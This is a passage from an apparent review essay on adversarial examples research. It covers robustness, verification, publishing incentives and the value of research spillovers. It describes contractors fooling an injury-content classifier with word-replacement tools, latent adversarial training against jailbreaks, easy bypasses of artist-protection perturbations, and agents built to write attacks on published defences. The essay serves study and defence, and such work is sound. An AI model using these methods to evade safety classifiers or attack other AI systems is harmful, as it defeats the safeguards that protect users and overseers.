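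Contractors in this project could write any text that described an injury and that the classifier judged safe, with no bound $\varepsilon$ on how far it could differ from an existing example. In later rounds, the team used GPT-3 to paraphrase successful examples, then gave the contractors a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. After each round, the team trained the classifier on the examples found.

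With the tool, contractors took 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, they took 20 and 44 minutes. The remaining failures also tended to be subtler. One text that fooled the original classifier mentioned a character's missing hand, while one of the worst that contractors found for the final version only implied that a character's father had died. Members of the research team could still find more blatant failures.

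On an ordinary sample of stories, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. With so few misses, the true miss rate for either could be from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could not detect even a large improvement. Both classifiers also blocked about a quarter of harmless texts, though raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. Much of the reliability came from this heavy blocking rather than from adversarial training.

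In a follow-up post later in 2022, the team was more critical of the project, which had fallen well short of its original goal of a filter that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through. The team did not take this as proof that the approach fails, because better training choices might have worked. This assessment seems right. Doubling the time an attacker needs is a real improvement, but an extra 13 minutes would not stop a determined attacker.

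### Perturbing a model's internal activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs a language model's internal activations, which avoids the difficulty of searching over discrete tokens. Activations vary continuously, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. Researchers had tried this on the hidden layers of image classifiers by 2019. Stephen Casper and colleagues applied it to language models with up to 7 billion weights in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024).

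*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective for a version that targets particular harmful answers. Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the model before the perturbed layer and $g_\theta$ the part after it. For a prompt $x$ with a harmless answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$, the method solves

$$\min_\theta\max_{\|\delta\|_2<\varepsilon}\ L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)-L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

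The perturbation makes the harmful answer more likely and the harmless one less likely, and training adjusts the model to reverse both effects. Researchers hope this also prevents failures that no known prompt triggers. But the bound limits changes to activations, and nobody knows which activations real prompts can produce. PGD may find perturbations that lead to internal states no text would cause, while some prompts may move the activations further than the bound allows.

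According to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, the targeted version resisted jailbreaks better than R2D2, an earlier form of adversarial training for language models, with far less computation. The method was still in use in 2026, when the study of sparse autoencoders included it as a comparison and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* applied it to three models to stop them leaking information. The training in the latter paper added a term that kept each model's answers close to the original model's, to keep it useful.

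### Proving what a network can do

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for a vote over noisy copies of an image. Verification instead analyses a network's weights to prove properties of the network itself. For example, a verifier has to show that the correct class keeps the highest score under every allowed perturbation to prove that a classifier is robust to them.

Zelazny, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate the main technique, called bound propagation, with a small network. Part of it adds the outputs of two units:

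$$h(a,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\qquad -1\le a,b\le 1$$

Suppose an engineer needs to know that $h$ never exceeds 2.5. The simplest method bounds each quantity separately. Both $a+b$ and $a-b$ lie between −2 and 2, so each unit's output is at most 2 and the total is at most 4. This bound is too loose because $a+b$ and $a-b$ cannot both equal 2.

A better method replaces each unit with straight lines that enclose it. If the input $z$ of a unit lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then

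$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}\qquad\text{for any }0\le\alpha\le1$$

With $l=-2$ and $u=2$, the upper line is $\tfrac12(z+2)$, and therefore

$$h(a,b)\ \le\ \tfrac12(a+b+2)+\tfrac12(a-b+2)\ =\ a+2\ \le\ 3$$

The two appearances of $b$ cancel, which the first method missed. The bound is still above 2.5, so the verifier splits the problem according to which units are switched on:

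| $a+b$ | $a-b$ | $h(a,b)$ | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | $2a$ | 2 |
| Positive | Negative | $a+b$ | 2 |
| Negative | Positive | $a-b$ | 2 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

The maximum is 2, which proves the claim. But two units gave four cases, and 300 units could give $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. Practical verifiers use the straight-line bounds to settle most of the problem, and split into cases only the units that still affect the result.

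*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method for certifying classifiers against adversarial examples. It works with ReLU and other activation functions. CROWN took about a minute on one processor core to certify an image for a network of more than 10,000 units, whereas an exact method could take hours for a network of 300. In exchange for this speed, CROWN may certify a smaller perturbation than the network can withstand.

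This work came partly from researchers in formal methods, who prove that software and hardware behave correctly. They were already interested in neural networks for safety-critical systems, and one of their first test cases was an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Adversarial examples gave them and machine learning researchers a precisely defined problem, and drew many more people to it.

### A competition for verifiers

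The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), the number of teams and the size of the networks grew from 2020 to 2022, and companies contributed some of the problems.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results. The winner, α,β-CROWN, builds on the 2018 method and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the stated property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which two people built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved.

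These success rates make the field look more capable than it is, because entrants vote on which sets of problems count and the people who design the problems keep many of the networks small. The competition's vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 weights and classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Verifiers also contain bugs, even though the scoring gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one. One unfinished tool gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one.

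Image classifiers have not yet reached high levels of proven robustness. One of the best networks trained for verification classifies 57.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that its predictions stay correct under perturbations of up to $\varepsilon=8/255$ for 35.5% of all test images. The highest-scoring network on RobustBench reaches 73.7% accuracy under attack at the same bound, but without proof. A faster verifier would hardly narrow the gap, because α,β-CROWN ran out of time on only 1.3% of the images.

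### Proofs for aircraft and drones

Verification is more useful for controllers, which often have only a few inputs. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks in VNN-COMP take five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and recommend a turn. Engineers can state a rule for a whole range of situations, which is more meaningful than a rule about tiny changes to one photograph. Some of the original checks took days and others never finished, while the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

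Other problems concern stability. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system, much like its energy, and if that number always falls as the system moves, the system must settle down. In one set of problems, verifiers must prove this for a neural network that controls a simulated quadrotor drone. In another, networks certify which states are safe, and a verifier must show that the system never leaves the safe region. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies bound propagation to a similar kind of certificate.

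A proof applies only to the model being analysed. The quadrotor problem replaces the drone's real physics with a small network trained to imitate it, so a proof that holds for the network might not hold for the drone. Even so, verification is in active use and spreading to new areas. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (October 2026) applies the same straight-line bounds to neural networks that encode data for transmission.

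### Perturbations as protection

People might protect their own pictures by adding small perturbations that mislead unwanted AI systems. Researchers at the University of Chicago built two well-known tools on this idea. Fawkes (2020) alters photographs of a person's face before the person posts them online. A face-recognition system trained on the altered photographs should learn the wrong features and fail to recognise the person in ordinary ones. Glaze (2023) does something similar for artists whose styles people copy by training image generators on their work.

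To protect a picture $x$, Glaze first makes a version $x_{\text{other}}$ in a different style. It then looks for a perturbation that gives the original similar features:

$$\min_\delta\ \big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x_{\text{other}})\big\|_2^2\quad\text{with the visible change kept small}$$

Here $\phi$ is the part of an image generator that turns a picture into features. The procedure closely resembles the feature matching that Ilyas's group used to filter CIFAR-10. *My Art My Choice* (2023) instead trains a network to produce protective perturbations and lets artists choose the strength.

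The Fawkes paper reported that the tool prevented recognition at least 95% of the time, and the Glaze paper reported success rates above 92% in surveys of artists. But the protector is in a weaker position than an ordinary attacker, because once a picture is online, the artist cannot change the copies that others have saved, and a copyist can wait for a better way to remove the perturbation.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr (2024) tested tools, downloaded millions of times, that are meant to stop AI models from imitating an artist's work. They found that every existing protection was easy to bypass, and confirmed this with a study in which people judged the imitations. Because the bypasses took little effort, the tools may not deter even casual copyists.

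Artists were still downloading such tools in 2025. Hönig and colleagues warned that the tools give them a false sense of security, which could lead some to publish work they would otherwise have kept offline.

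## Publishing habits, standards of evidence and careers

Research on adversarial examples grew from a specialty into a field that produces thousands of papers a year. Many of the proposed defences did not work, yet leading conferences kept accepting papers on them for years, because testing a defence properly is hard and researchers had little to gain from breaking their own work. These failures pushed researchers towards stricter habits, and some took those habits into jobs at AI companies.

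### Counting the papers

The best-known record of the field's size is a public list of papers that Nicholas Carlini kept. He called it unfiltered, so inclusion is not a sign of quality. On a reading list for newcomers, last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) put the total at "1000+". The public list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. It grew by an average of at most about 2,200 papers a year between the two dates.

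Earlier counts are harder to compare. Biggio and Roli found more than 150 papers in the two years before their 2017 survey. In the keynote *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, Evans (2018) used Google Scholar to project about 1,240 papers for 2018. That is high compared with Carlini's total, probably because Google Scholar also finds papers that only mention adversarial examples.

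A group at Waseda University has continued the list with a program trained on Carlini's entries. The program scores each new paper by its words and includes those that score at least 40%. It added 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026. The field is clearly still busy, but the list covers more than small changes to images. The entries for August 2026 include work on jailbreaks, poisoned training data and prompt injection, and a test of programs that detect machine-written Hindi, Telugu and Tamil.

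*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many papers propose defences. The team started with 612,495 papers uploaded to arXiv over ten years. A simple classifier picked out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o narrowed these to 1,652 that might propose a defence. The true number is probably lower, because the team kept doubtful cases.

### Defences published, broken and replaced

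By the time one group had broken a defence, other researchers had usually published new ones, often built to stop the latest attack. Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, complained that such defences work only against "a very particular instantiation of that attack", and compared them to the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

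In *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini presented the history of defences as a list of conferences from 2016 onward, each followed by the word "broken". Carlini and colleagues likewise wrote in their 2019 checklist that most defence papers are "quickly shown to be incorrect".

Most defences have probably never had a published refutation. *AutoAdvExBench* counted over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later studies had shown to be ineffective. Even if only half of its 1,652 candidate papers really propose a defence, the refuted ones make up only about 4% of those defences. Many of the others are closely related to adversarial training, which has held up, so it would be wrong to assume that they all fail. The checking also depended on very few people. Carlini wrote or co-wrote four of the five studies that *AutoAdvExBench* cited for its count.

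### Why reviewers accepted flawed defences

*Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) tried to explain why top conferences had accepted thirteen more defences that Carlini had helped to break. One reason it gave was that strong attacks are hard to design, especially for people trained to make models work rather than fail. Knowing that a defence might only make gradients useless to an attacker helped little. Several of the papers argued at length that their defences did more than this, and every one of those arguments was wrong.

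Carlini also blamed a shortage of qualified reviewers. The most recent meetings of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences, had each received between 50 and 100 defence papers. Suppose a share $q$ of the available reviewers can evaluate a defence properly, and each paper gets three reviewers at random. The chance that a paper gets no qualified reviewer is

$$(1-q)^3$$

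With $q = 0.5$, this is one in eight, or about nine of 75 papers. The real value of $q$ is unknown, but it would have to be very high for a conference to catch every flawed defence.

Publication incentives also discouraged researchers from testing their own defences thoroughly. Someone who has spent six months building a defence gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences rarely accept negative results. Carlini thought that busy people put their time elsewhere when nobody required a strong attack and the best possible outcome was an unpublishable paper. He did not accuse anyone of running weak tests on purpose.

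Reviewers also expected a defence to work under every threat model and to reach very high accuracy. Carlini thought that any paper claiming this was wrong. If he was right, reviewers were favouring mistaken papers, because a researcher who tested a modest defence with a weak attack would report much higher accuracy than one who tested it carefully, and would have a better chance of acceptance.

Researchers who published a flawed defence faced a small penalty, and it came slowly. According to Carlini and colleagues, academics do not usually regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution. People who wanted to publish attacks therefore tended to break eight, ten or thirteen defences at once, and a flawed defence could go unrefuted until someone had collected enough of them for a paper.

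AI agents may make it less work to check defences. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether an agent can write a working attack when given a defence paper and its code. In early 2025 the best agent succeeded on 21% of the defences taken from real research code. Another agent broke 75% of a set of defences that Google researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of the real ones, so much of the difficulty lay in understanding messy code. AI models have become much better at programming since then, and a conference could now plausibly run such an agent on every defence it receives, though a failed attack would still be little evidence that the defence works.

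### The opposite complaint

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that the many broken defences made reviewers too suspicious, so that a new defence has to be almost perfect. They describe two papers that ICLR rejected in 2020. A reviewer of one called it "merely a clever version of gradient masking" (another name for obfuscated gradients) but offered no attack that would prove this. The reviewers of the other told its authors to try adaptive attacks. The authors replied that they already had and asked how to design a better one, but got no answer.

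Eykholt and colleagues say that attack papers face much less scrutiny. Their main example, from a leading security conference in 2023, attacks a program that looks for improper access to hospital records. The paper assumes that the attacker is a doctor or nurse who has full access to the detection model and knows about other people's use of the records. In the version with partial knowledge, the attacker knows about 30% of a week's log, or nearly 25,000 requests. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who works every day would see about 140.

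By one count, two major security conferences in 2023 had 21 attack papers and only 4 defence papers on this kind of attack. *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on the AI security of self-driving cars, shows a similar imbalance. Of the 53 papers it covers, 48 found new attacks and 8 developed effective new defences.

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, made a broader count from the reference lists of 16 surveys on AI security and privacy. These cite 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attacks for every defence. The balance varies greatly between conferences:

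| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |

The overall ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. One survey, on black-box attacks, cites 34.4 attack papers for every defence paper, so it must cite at least 172 attack papers, more than a quarter of all the attack papers counted. Zhang points out that 11 of the 16 surveys cite more attacks than defences, but the most lopsided of these are about a type of attack, and the surveys that cite more defences are mostly about a type of defence. The differences between conferences are more informative, although the surveys' choice of topics affects those too.

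Those differences also help reconcile the two complaints. Carlini was mainly worried about machine learning conferences, where defences are at least as common as attacks, while Eykholt's paper counts come from security conferences, where attacks dominate. Carlini has the better evidence about machine learning conferences, because he and his colleagues broke every defence they chose, whereas Eykholt and colleagues say they make no judgement about whether the two rejected defences worked.

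The two sides agree that conferences should accept defences that claim to work only against a limited but realistic attacker. Carlini wanted this, and so do Eykholt and colleagues, who tested one such defence that monitors the whole system instead of changing the model. An attack on a classifier usually sends it many nearly identical images, so their detector compares each new image with the last 50. It caught 93 of 100 PGD attacks on an adversarially trained network and raised no false alarms on more than 130,000 ordinary images and voice commands. When the attacker mixed in 35 rounds of harmless images between attempts, the detector still caught 75, but longer gaps defeated it almost every time.

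Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that this detector would not stop someone who has a copy of the model and can prepare the attack in private. The test for false alarms was also easy, because test datasets contain few near-identical photographs, while ordinary users may send several in a row. The detector is still a useful obstacle for a service that keeps its model secret, but a reviewer who demanded complete robustness would have to reject it.

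### What researchers now expect of each other

By 2020 the standard advice was to state a threat model, release the code and the trained model, and run an adaptive attack. Researchers started running adaptive attacks before they learned to run them well. Ten of the thirteen defence papers in the 2020 study included an adaptive attack, and Carlini considered this a big improvement even though the attacks were too weak. Google's self-study course in evaluating robustness let people practise on 24 simplified defences. *AutoAdvExBench* took its teaching exercises from this course.

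*AutoAdvExBench* also measured how useful released code is. It selected 211 varied defence papers with public code from the 1,652 candidates and tried to run each one. After a few hours' work per defence, it could reproduce only 46 papers, or 22%. Most failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions for installing the code or training the model. The paper stresses that this does not make the other papers wrong. But published code keeps a defence checkable for only a few years unless someone maintains it, which is a good reason to publish the trained model as well.

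Papers that break many defences also came to be accepted at the same conferences as the defences themselves. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr's group, breaks thirteen defences but presents its methods as the main contribution. Other researchers could therefore learn from each failure. Such papers also helped people who were good at finding faults build a reputation, although breaking a single defence still earned little credit.

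A refutation can also improve a defence. Eykholt and colleagues give the example of AI-Guardian, a defence published at a security conference in 2023. It had flaws, but its designers worked with the people who tested it and produced a better version. Eykholt and colleagues see this as a reason to publish imperfect defences, provided that the claims are clear enough to test.

### Open criticism in *Distill*

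The 2019 exchange about non-robust features was an unusual experiment in public review, because all six comments were signed and appeared next to replies from Engstrom and colleagues. They also promised to revise the paper to clarify what they had not meant to claim.

The discussion also produced new research. Reiichiro Nakano had found that robust networks are better at copying the style of one picture onto another. In response, Engstrom and colleagues tested more networks and found that the copying works best with layers that resist perturbations, even in networks whose final predictions do not.

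The *Distill* discussion was far more productive than the ICLR reviews that Eykholt and colleagues describe, in which a reviewer could voice a suspicion without testing it and the authors' question went unanswered. In *Distill*, critics had to produce evidence under their own names. Readers could see both sides, which they needed to do because the authors wrote the summaries of their own replies. In one summary, they write that Nakkiran's experiments "neatly" complement their thesis, which understates the disagreement in his article, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*.

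A single discussion of a famous paper cannot show that the format would work more widely. Each comment took substantial research effort, and few people would do the same for 50 to 100 submissions at every conference. The format may be best suited to papers that many others plan to build on.

### Security or science

Many of these disputes arose because researchers had different reasons for doing the same experiments. Security researchers had been meeting to discuss attacks on machine learning since at least 2007, and Biggio and Roli complained that newcomers dated the field to 2014 and misunderstood how to evaluate security. Evans compared the field's standards with those of older fields. He noted that cryptographers require proofs and that proofs are common in system security, but for adversarial machine learning he wrote only "making progress?".

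He also looked at how the papers at his own workshop defined an adversarial example. Six limited the size of the change to the input, as image researchers do. Three required the altered input to keep the behaviour that matters to the attacker, so that a malicious file, for example, must still do its damage. The second definition is closer to a real attack, but the first is easier to study and was more common, even at a security workshop.

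Real attackers have shown little interest in the methods that researchers developed. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study of a system that detects fraudulent web pages, which found that the few people evading it used simple tricks such as blurring, cropping and misspelling. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* similarly notes that a driver who wants to avoid a traffic camera can put mud on the licence plate instead of an adversarial perturbation.

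Rando and colleagues propose that every paper should say whether it studies a real security problem or tries to improve scientific understanding, and that reviewers should judge it accordingly. A security paper could then address a vaguely defined problem, such as harmful chatbot answers, if the danger is clear and immediate. A scientific paper should study a problem defined precisely enough to measure, even if no attacker would care about it.

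Under this rule, a paper on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ would count as science. Nobody could fault it for using an unrealistic attacker, but nobody could claim that it made self-driving cars safer either. The rule would not excuse weak testing. It might also be hard to enforce, because a security motive makes a paper sound more important and many researchers sincerely have both scientific and security motives.

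### From breaking classifiers to AI companies

Affiliations printed on papers show where some researchers moved. According to the biography for his 2019 talk *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini had finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2018, worked at Google Brain, and had won best paper awards at a security conference and at ICML. He was at Google DeepMind when *AutoAdvExBench* appeared in 2025, and the 2026 version of the paper by Javier Rando and colleagues lists him at Anthropic. Rando moved from ETH Zurich to Anthropic between the same two papers.

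Florian Tramèr was at Stanford in 2020 and later moved to ETH Zurich, where he worked with Rando and with Edoardo Debenedetti, first author on AgentDojo. Stephen Casper and Dan Hendrycks changed subject. Casper went from attacking image classifiers to leading a paper arguing that auditors need more than black-box access to an AI system. Hendrycks, one of the *Distill* commentators, went on to work on *Humanity's Last Exam*.

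These cases show that experience with adversarial examples was useful in later work on testing AI systems. *AutoAdvExBench* is a direct example, since its designers also meant it as an early warning that AI agents might attack other AI systems. But the careers of a handful of prominent people don't show what happened to the thousands who wrote the other papers, and some of the prominent researchers might have moved into AI safety anyway.

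### What the field cost

One drawback of the same habits was that they narrowed the research. Eykholt and colleagues found that all 31 defences against this kind of attack in a widely used IBM software toolbox either filtered the inputs or tried to improve the model. None monitored users or limited how often they could query the system. The *AutoAdvExBench* team found dozens of variants of adversarial training that differed only in training details and could all be attacked in the same way.

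Exaggeration was another problem. Some people who work on AI safety grew tired of papers that presented resistance to small perturbations as progress towards safe AI in general. Zhang argues that researchers also exaggerate how well attacks work by testing them under favourable conditions. For example, attacks that reconstruct private training data from a model's updates often work best when each update comes from a single training example, which is rare in practice.

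The time that talented people spent on this research is the hardest of its downsides to assess. If each of the 1,652 candidate papers took one person six months, the period Carlini mentioned, they took about 800 person-years in total. The true figure could be well above or below this, since most papers have several authors and some of the candidates are not defences. Many of these people might otherwise have worked on other machine learning benchmarks, so AI safety did not necessarily lose 800 person-years of research.

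The best argument for the field's narrow focus is that it let researchers discover their mistakes, because a program could check whether an attack had succeeded. Rando and colleagues argue that problems that can be checked this way let researchers measure progress, compare methods and build on earlier results. Researchers in a field with vaguer goals might make just as many false claims and never find out, so the long record of broken defences is partly a result of having a clear test.

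That defence is convincing as a reason to choose a precise problem, but less convincing as a reason for so many people to work on it. The test would have stayed clear without dozens of near-identical training methods. More papers also meant more claims to check, and the number of people willing to check them did not keep up.

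## How to judge research by its spillovers

Research that misses its goal can still be worthwhile if it proves useful elsewhere. Listing the useful things that came afterwards is not enough to show this, because some of them would have happened anyway and others may not last. Philosophers of science have long argued about how to tell whether a line of research is going well, and economists have tried to measure how much research benefits people who did not pay for it. Neither group has a ready-made test for a case like adversarial examples, but their work provides most of what such a test needs.

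### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, argued that philosophers should judge whole research programmes rather than single theories. He described a programme as having a "hard core" of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails, and a set of problem-solving techniques. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation are a hard core. When a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian keeps the laws and checks the other assumptions, such as how the atmosphere bends light, or looks for an unknown planet.

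Lakatos judged a research programme by whether it led to surprising predictions that came true. He did not count failures against it, because every programme always faces counterexamples. Halley used Newton's theory to calculate that a comet would return 72 years later, and it did. In a degenerating programme, people invent theories only to fit facts they already know. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose supporters had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialised country and came up with an explanation after it happened in Russia.

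By this standard, most of the search for defences was degenerating. Researchers kept assuming that some extra step would make an ordinary network robust, and changed the step after each new attack. With each defence they in effect predicted that future attackers would fail, and they were usually wrong. Adversarial training is the main exception. Mądry's group conjectured in 2017 that no gradient-based attack would do much better than theirs, and three years later AutoAttack lowered their network's accuracy by less than two points more than their own attack had.

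The account of non-robust features did better still. It implied that a network could learn to recognise real cats from pictures that look like other things but are labelled "cat". Few people would have expected this result, which other groups have since replicated.

The field therefore contained both progressive and degenerating programmes. They studied the same phenomenon and used the same benchmarks, but they had no common hard core of assumptions, so Lakatos's test cannot be used to judge them all together. It is also unclear how to apply the test to a better way of evaluating defences, because a method makes no predictions by itself.

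### Counting solved problems

In *The Philosophy of Progress* (1981), the American philosopher Larry Laudan restated the view of his earlier book that scientists should prefer the theory that solves more of the important problems. A theory solves a problem if, together with the starting conditions, it logically implies the facts that need explaining, whether or not the theory is true. Newton's theory explained why the Earth is slightly flattened, and it still counts as having solved that problem although physicists now regard it as false.

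This measure suits spillovers because it does not depend on what the researchers set out to explain. If the idea of non-robust features also explains why the saliency maps of ordinary networks look like noise, that counts as a second solved problem.

Solved problems are hard to count. Noretta Koertge's *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* pressed Laudan on his need to count and weigh them, and he admitted that he still lacked clear rules for telling one problem from another or comparing their importance. Robust image classification could count as one unsolved problem or as a separate one for every dataset and every value of ε. A critic can therefore make the failure look larger by splitting it into more problems, and a defender can do the same with the successes.

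Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it is more useful here. He thought it reasonable for sixteenth-century astronomers to work on Copernicus's theory, but not yet to accept it, because the evidence did not favour it over its rivals. His rule is to pursue the research tradition that makes faster progress than its rivals, as von Eckardt (1990) states it in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* before criticising it. The CIFAR-10 record rose much faster before 2020 than after it. If that score is a fair measure of progress, working on defences was a much better choice in 2018 than in 2022.

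### Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos allowed a research programme time to develop and judged it only with hindsight, because what looks like decline may be the start of a long advance. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, Paul Feyerabend replied that this standard has practical force only with a time limit. Without one, he said, it is a "verbal ornament", but whatever the limit, one can always ask "why not wait a little longer?"

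Someone who applied Lakatos's test to research on defences in 2018 or 2020 could have justified either stopping or continuing. By the middle of 2018, Carlini and his colleagues had broken ten detectors and most of a conference's new defences, which might have seemed a good reason to stop. Two years later, the record for defences on CIFAR-10 was rising fast, which seemed a good reason to continue, but progress then slowed.

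Lakatos accepted much of this. He wrote that his method did not offer "instant rationality", that new programmes may need decades, and that it is not dishonest to stay with a degenerating one. But he did require researchers to keep a public record of successes and failures, a rule that can be applied without hindsight. Testing a defense with a weak attack undermines that record, even when nobody intends to mislead, because it can record the defense as successful when it is not.

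Feyerabend's objection is strong against anyone who wants advice about what to do next. It matters less for judging work from years ago, although some of the results may still be too recent to judge.

### Why economists expect too little research

Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that companies have too little reason to pay for basic research, because most of the benefits go to others. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained the problem in terms of information. Suppose a company's tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who then uses the metal for that purpose benefits from the tests, as does an inventor who decides to examine related metals, and no patent system could make all of them pay.

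Selling the information directly is also hard, because buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they know it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Research is risky too, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Arrow concluded that private companies would do less research than society needs. He expected the shortfall to be greatest for basic research, whose results are useful mainly to other researchers.

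In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of this but thought that both men had underestimated the uncertainty by assuming that people could at least estimate the odds of each outcome. Nelson wrote that in many real cases, the people involved had not imagined the path that events took, so they could not have given it any odds.

These arguments support funding research in general more strongly than they support funding any particular field. Most work on adversarial examples was public, and it earned researchers publications and reputations more than profits. Arrow recognised that rewards other than money sustain much basic research. Such rewards can draw too many people to a topic or too few, and the dozens of near-identical variants of adversarial training suggest that they drew too many to this one.

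Arrow's rule for how much to spend on research also concerns the next project, not the average one. Society should put resources into research until a little more would bring the same expected benefit there as elsewhere. Suppose a field's first 100 papers lead to outside benefits worth 90 units, and the next 900 add only 10. The average paper is worth 0.1 units, but the later papers average about 0.011. A favorable account of the field's spillovers could therefore be accurate and still be a poor reason to fund another paper.

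### What the measurements show

Spillovers are difficult to measure because companies in a promising field tend both to spend more on research and to prosper. In a simple comparison, the effect of the field's promise would look like an effect of the spending. To address this, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, used changes in US federal and state tax incentives, which altered the cost of research for reasons that had little to do with how promising it was.

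A company's research can help others that use similar technology, and it can also take business from competitors. Bloom and colleagues found that the benefit was larger, and estimated that the gross return to society was at least twice the return to the company. In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from about 3 to about 4.

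These are averages for American companies, so we can't multiply the value of a particular field by three or four. Research by smaller firms benefited society less, because those firms tend to work in technological niches where few others can use the results. Adversarial examples researchers used the same networks, datasets and gradient methods as the rest of machine learning, which probably made their results easier for others to use.

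*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) studies how grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, affect patenting by companies. Quirks in the NIH's peer review rules gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The team traced links from particular grants to later company patents, so they could also count patents for diseases other than the one a grant was for. In the working paper, which a journal published in revised form in 2019, an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.3 patents. The team cautioned that a patent's value is hard to determine.

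How often medical research leads to unexpected results is an old political question. Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 report shaped American science policy, argued that medical progress often came from remote and unexpected sources. NIH directors have repeated the point when Congress wanted to spend more on particular diseases. Bhaven Sampat, in a 2014 paper reviewed by Jotwell, objected that "serendipity is a hypothesis, not a fact" and that it needed testing.

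Sampat later joined a much larger test, *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024), which covered more than 90,000 NIH grants, worth $94.1 billion, and the resulting publications. NIH assigns each grant to categories such as a disease or a type of research. The team trained a program on these assignments, used it to categorise the publications, and checked each publication for categories that its grant did not have. They found at least one in 70% of cases, or 58% after merging very similar categories.

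That figure depends partly on the program's mistakes. If it wrongly added a category 10% of the time for each of six possible ones, 47% of publications would seem to have strayed even if none had:

$$1-0.9^6\approx 0.47$$

When the team checked the method by hand, experts agreed with 18 of 19 unexpected results in a sample of disease-focused grants. This suggests that most such results are real, although the sample was small. A larger problem is that the study measures how often research changes subject, and a paper in a new category may not have helped anyone.

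Grants aimed at a disease or at clinical work were less likely to lead to results in other areas, as Bush would have expected. But grants from targeted calls, in which NIH asks for work on a specified problem, were slightly more likely to do so. A narrow aim does not seem to prevent spillovers, which fits the history of adversarial examples.

Ohid Yaqub, a member of the same team, had published a classification of serendipity in 2018. Some researchers look for one thing and solve a different problem, while others solve their own problem by an unexpected route. Still others have no particular problem in mind, and their result solves one that already exists or arises later. These distinctions help assign credit for spillovers. Neuroscientists who control a monkey's neurons with robust networks are using a solution developed for a different problem, so adversarial research deserves some credit.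 Carlini's group reached their own field's goal by an unexpected route when they certified ImageNet classifiers with an existing diffusion model. That was a spillover into adversarial research, and the people who developed image generators deserve some of the credit.

### Five questions about a spillover

To decide how much credit a line of research deserves for a later benefit, one needs answers to five questions:

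1. Did the later work depend on the earlier work?
2. Would the benefit have come anyway, and if so, when?
3. Has it held up?
4. What harm came with it?
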